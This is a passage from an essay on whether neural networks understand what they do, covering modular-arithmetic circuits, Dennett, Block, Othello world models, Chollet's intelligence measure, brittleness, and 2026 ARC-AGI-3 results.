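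Their best example of principled understanding comes from a tiny network. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network was trained on only some of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

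The researchers then worked out how it did this. The network had come to represent each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two rotations. It scored each possible answer c by how close it lay to the end of the combined rotation:

score(c) = Σ cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how many times faster a given circle turns than the slowest one. The sum runs over several circles because one is not enough. The table shows why, using 55 + 71 and two example speeds.

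| Possible answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 61 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.91 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 12, and the fast one barely separates it from 61. Together the circles rule out 12 and 61, but 10's score is still close to 13's. The network used five circles, so only the correct answer scored high on all of them.

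This network can do nothing else. It would fail any out-of-distribution test that changed the rule even slightly, such as by using a clock of 114 hours. Yet it has a compact method that gives the right answer to sums that were not in its training data. If that counts as understanding one principle, then even extreme narrowness does not show that a system understands nothing.

Beckmann and Queloz think it does count as understanding, and say that the network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The network can handle new cases, as Hills requires, but it cannot follow or give an explanation, so their judgement is generous. A pocket calculator is a harder problem for them, because it also produces every answer from one compact procedure, and few people would say that it understands addition. They could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas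 engineers built the calculator's method into it, but a student can understand a rule equally well whether she discovered it or was taught it. So either the calculator understands addition a little, or understanding a rule takes more than containing it, perhaps the connections to other knowledge that Elgin describes.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett would accept that the calculator understands a little. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that nature is full of "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will then get all the food, but the chick doesn't know this. Natural selection produced the competence, as training produces a network's.

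Dennett holds that comprehension is made of competences and comes in degrees, although his phrase "competence without comprehension" may suggest that it is something separate, which a system either has or lacks. Elsewhere he asks whether a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" understands the sentence. The child may know that doctors help sick people without knowing that they need a qualification, or that a doctor can also be a liar. Choosing one of these facts as the point where the child goes from repeating the sentence to understanding it would be arbitrary.

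On Dennett's view, a network that fails on noise lacks one of the competences that make up a person's understanding of dogs. It also lacks most of the others, such as expecting a dog to bark or to need feeding. "It understands nothing" is then a rough way of saying "it understands very little", and the failure on noise is only slight further evidence for that. A drawback of this view is that even a thermostat has some understanding. Anyone who finds that absurd needs another way to decide which systems understand, and the usual proposal is to look at how the system works.

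### The machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the best-known case for judging a system by its inner processing. Block imagines that programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, a vast but finite number, and stored them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further reply, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block holds that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

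A common objection is that nobody could build such a machine, because the list would not fit in the universe. Block replies that he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute it.

The objection does matter for real networks. There are about 10^1,888 possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. The digit reader described earlier has 56,714 parameters, fewer than one for each of its training images. It cannot be looking up its answers, so it must rely on regularities in the images. But a regularity may be as shallow as "the ink is light", so a system that is not Block's machine may still lack understanding.

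Block's argument is usually used to warn against inferring understanding from good behaviour, but it also applies to inferring a lack of understanding from bad behaviour. If understanding depends on inner processing, a system with the right processing might still fail a test because something else interferes. Anyone who accepts the argument should be equally reluctant to make either inference.

Researchers can now examine the processing itself. Li and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, trained a language model on written records of games of Othello, a board game in which a single move can turn over many of the opponent's discs. The model was never shown a board or the rules. They withheld from training all games that began with a particular move, a quarter of the possible games, and the model still chose legal moves in them. It seems to have done more than follow statistical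 patterns in the records. Linear classifiers like those used on vision networks could recover the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal responses. When researchers altered this internal record of the board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

The model was therefore using a representation of the board, unlike Block's machine. But it did not always use this representation, and seemed to rely more on simple rules of thumb towards the end of a game, when few squares are left. A yes-or-no answer to whether the model "understands Othello" would leave out this difference.

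### Causal models

Lake and colleagues, whose account of learning handwritten characters supports premise 4, also make a broader argument about understanding, in which they distinguish recognising patterns from building models of what causes what. A person with a causal model of a situation can explain what happened, imagine what would have happened under different conditions, and plan how to bring something about. Lake and colleagues trace this ability to knowledge of how objects move and what people want, which appears in infancy, and to a habit of building new ideas out of old parts.

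One of their examples is a network that wrote captions for photographs. It described an aeroplane in the middle of a crash as parked at an airport. The network had recognised the plane but not the crash.

Lake and colleagues' main example is Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. One network practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions came close to the professional's score, but only after hundreds of hours. Lake and colleagues then imagine changing the goal. A person who knows the game can immediately try to lose as quickly as possible, or to finish as close to 1,000 points as possible without going over. The network would have to retrain, because it had learned which actions raise the score, not how the game works.

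The changed goals test understanding better than a grainy picture does, because the images stay the same and the same knowledge has to be used in a new way. This is close to Hills and Elgin's idea of understanding. An image classifier cannot take such a test, which supports the claim that standard classifiers do not understand what they label, but does not show that they have learned nothing about the structure of what they see. The Othello model shows that a network trained only to predict can develop a model of its subject, so the contrast between recognising patterns and building models is less sharp in practice than it first appears.

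### Skill and the ability to learn

The Frostbite comparison is partly about how much practice each player needed. François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He also ranks systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise, because its programmer has covered every case. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a familiar distribution, as when a network labels new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a wide range of related tasks, as a robot would have to do to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones. Chollet's examples of this come from living things, above all people.

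An in-distribution test measures local generalisation. Tests with noise or blur measure slightly broader generalisation, because the images are unforeseen, but the task is still to name the object. So a network could pass every test on distorted photographs and still be far from what Chollet means by general intelligence.

He does not measure intelligence by skill, because engineers can buy skill by giving a system more built-in knowledge or more practice. The networks that learned to beat people at one kind of noise, but not at a similar kind, are an example. Chollet's definition therefore divides by what the system started with. Leaving out several technical terms, it is

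intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience) ]

In practice, when we compare a teenager with SWAG, the network trained on Instagram pictures, we can estimate how many images each has seen, but not how much knowledge evolution built into the teenager.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all we ordinarily mean by the word. It is even more doubtful that understanding is just efficient learning. Some people with damage to the brain's memory system can hardly learn any new facts, yet they still understand what they learned before. A trained network with fixed weights also can't learn lasting new facts, but that alone does not show that it understands nothing.

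Beckmann and Queloz borrow a distinction from psychology between crystallised and fluid understanding. Crystallised understanding is what a system has already learned, such as the method for adding on a clock. Fluid understanding is the ability to find a new rule for a new kind of problem. Small vision networks, as researchers normally test them, have no fluid understanding because they apply fixed weights to one image at a time. Whether they have any crystallised understanding depends on what they learned in training.

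### Brittleness as evidence

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) call the brittleness of AI systems, meaning their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, a key indicator that these systems lack understanding. Their clearest example is BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a reasoning test. Each question gave a short argument and two opposite statements, and BERT had to pick the statement that fitted the argument. Other researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about chance.

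This is good evidence that BERT's high score did not come from understanding the arguments, because the altered test removed a clue but kept everything a reader would need. Adding noise to a photograph is different, because it degrades information that even a viewer with perfect understanding would need.

Brittleness is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding when a system uses several mechanisms at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix" of memorised text, rules of thumb and more principled methods, running in parallel. In one case, researchers found a part of a model that handled the logical form of an argument correctly. Other parts, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, sometimes overrode it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples and institutions than one about apples and fruit. This mistake looks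 like a failure to understand logic, although the model contained a mechanism that got the logic right. The bird classifier whose background clue outweighed what it had learned about birds is a similar case from vision.

People rely on rules of thumb too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for simpler explanations that cover more. They think this is why a person's good answers deserve more trust than a model's. This is a reason to be careful with such models, though the models could still understand some things.

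Mitchell and Krakauer also allow for this. They associate human understanding with compact causal models, such as Newton's law of gravity in place of Ptolemy's many circles, and suggest that systems that exploit huge numbers of correlations may have a different mode of understanding. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But if every successful method counts as its own mode of understanding, "it understands" means no more than "it works". Beckmann and Queloz handle this better, since each of their three kinds of understanding requires a particular internal organisation whose presence or absence researchers can test for.

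### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The limits of a ResNet-50 can show that other networks understand nothing only if those networks have the same limits. The largest models no longer have them on most distorted photographs, and recent tests of generalisation use harder material.

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds on Chollet's ideas, released one such test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It resembles the Frostbite challenge. A system plays abstract games it has not seen before, without instructions, and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. According to The Decoder, the best scored 0.37 per cent.

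These percentages are based on a score for each level, which depends on the square of the ratio of the number of actions people needed to the number the system needed. A system that takes twice as many actions as people to finish a level gets a quarter of the credit, so the percentages are not shares of games won.

The claim that people can solve everything can also be true of people as a group without being true of each person. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two of them solved it, so a particular person may well have failed a task that counts as solvable by people.

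By September 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a new general-purpose model from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8 per cent as the comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

A more famous figure, 99.9 per cent, comes from a different set-up of the same test. The standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while this one also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. There, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median for people who completed the level. That median leaves out everyone who failed.

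The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 is an example of performance falling short of competence. Keeping a record of the model's own reasoning removes an obstacle but teaches it nothing about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad would also do worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, though OpenAI has an interest in attributing a low score to the test.

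Astra's score is strong evidence against the claim that no network can learn an unfamiliar task from a little experience. Astra did well in these games at much of what Lake and colleagues found missing in the Frostbite network, such as working out how a game functions from a few tries. ARC Prize describes it turning each game into a compact set of rules, written in a shorthand it made up. In the standard set-up, it can remember earlier moves only through those notes, so they are evidence of both how it plays and how well.

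However, the score does not measure intelligence exactly as Chollet defined it. Counting actions controls for experience within a game but not for the extensive training that came before. Some of the games are public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar ones. The same worry arose over CLIP and sketches. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' concern that much of Astra's record performance came from tuning how tasks are presented to it. Such tuning may help explain the 99.9 per cent score, but it explains less of the rise from 7.8 to 62.7, because both models used the standard set-up for those scores. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

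Astra's success is not evidence that a small network such as a ResNet-50 understands dogs, because Astra is a different system with different training. It also doesn't settle what understanding is. Dennett can say that Astra comprehends more than its predecessors, while a follower of Block will want to know what happens inside it before judging whether it understands.

Some people would deny that Astra understands, whatever its score. Mitchell and Krakauer report the view that a model trained on text learns the form of language without its meaning, so it can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. In a 2022 survey they cite, 480 language researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. If meaning requires a body or experience, these models do not understand language, however many tests they pass.

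Others do argue from mistakes. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes how Marcus and Ernest Davis collected errors by language models that they took as signs of a lack of understanding. Lacking understanding is a narrower claim than lacking a mind, and errors alone cannot support the wider claim. A dog would fail every level of ARC-AGI-3, and many four-year-olds misread two-tone pictures. Nobody concludes that dogs and small children have no minds, because so much other evidence shows that they do. People disagree about whether any such evidence exists for a network, and a list of its mistakes does not settle that question.
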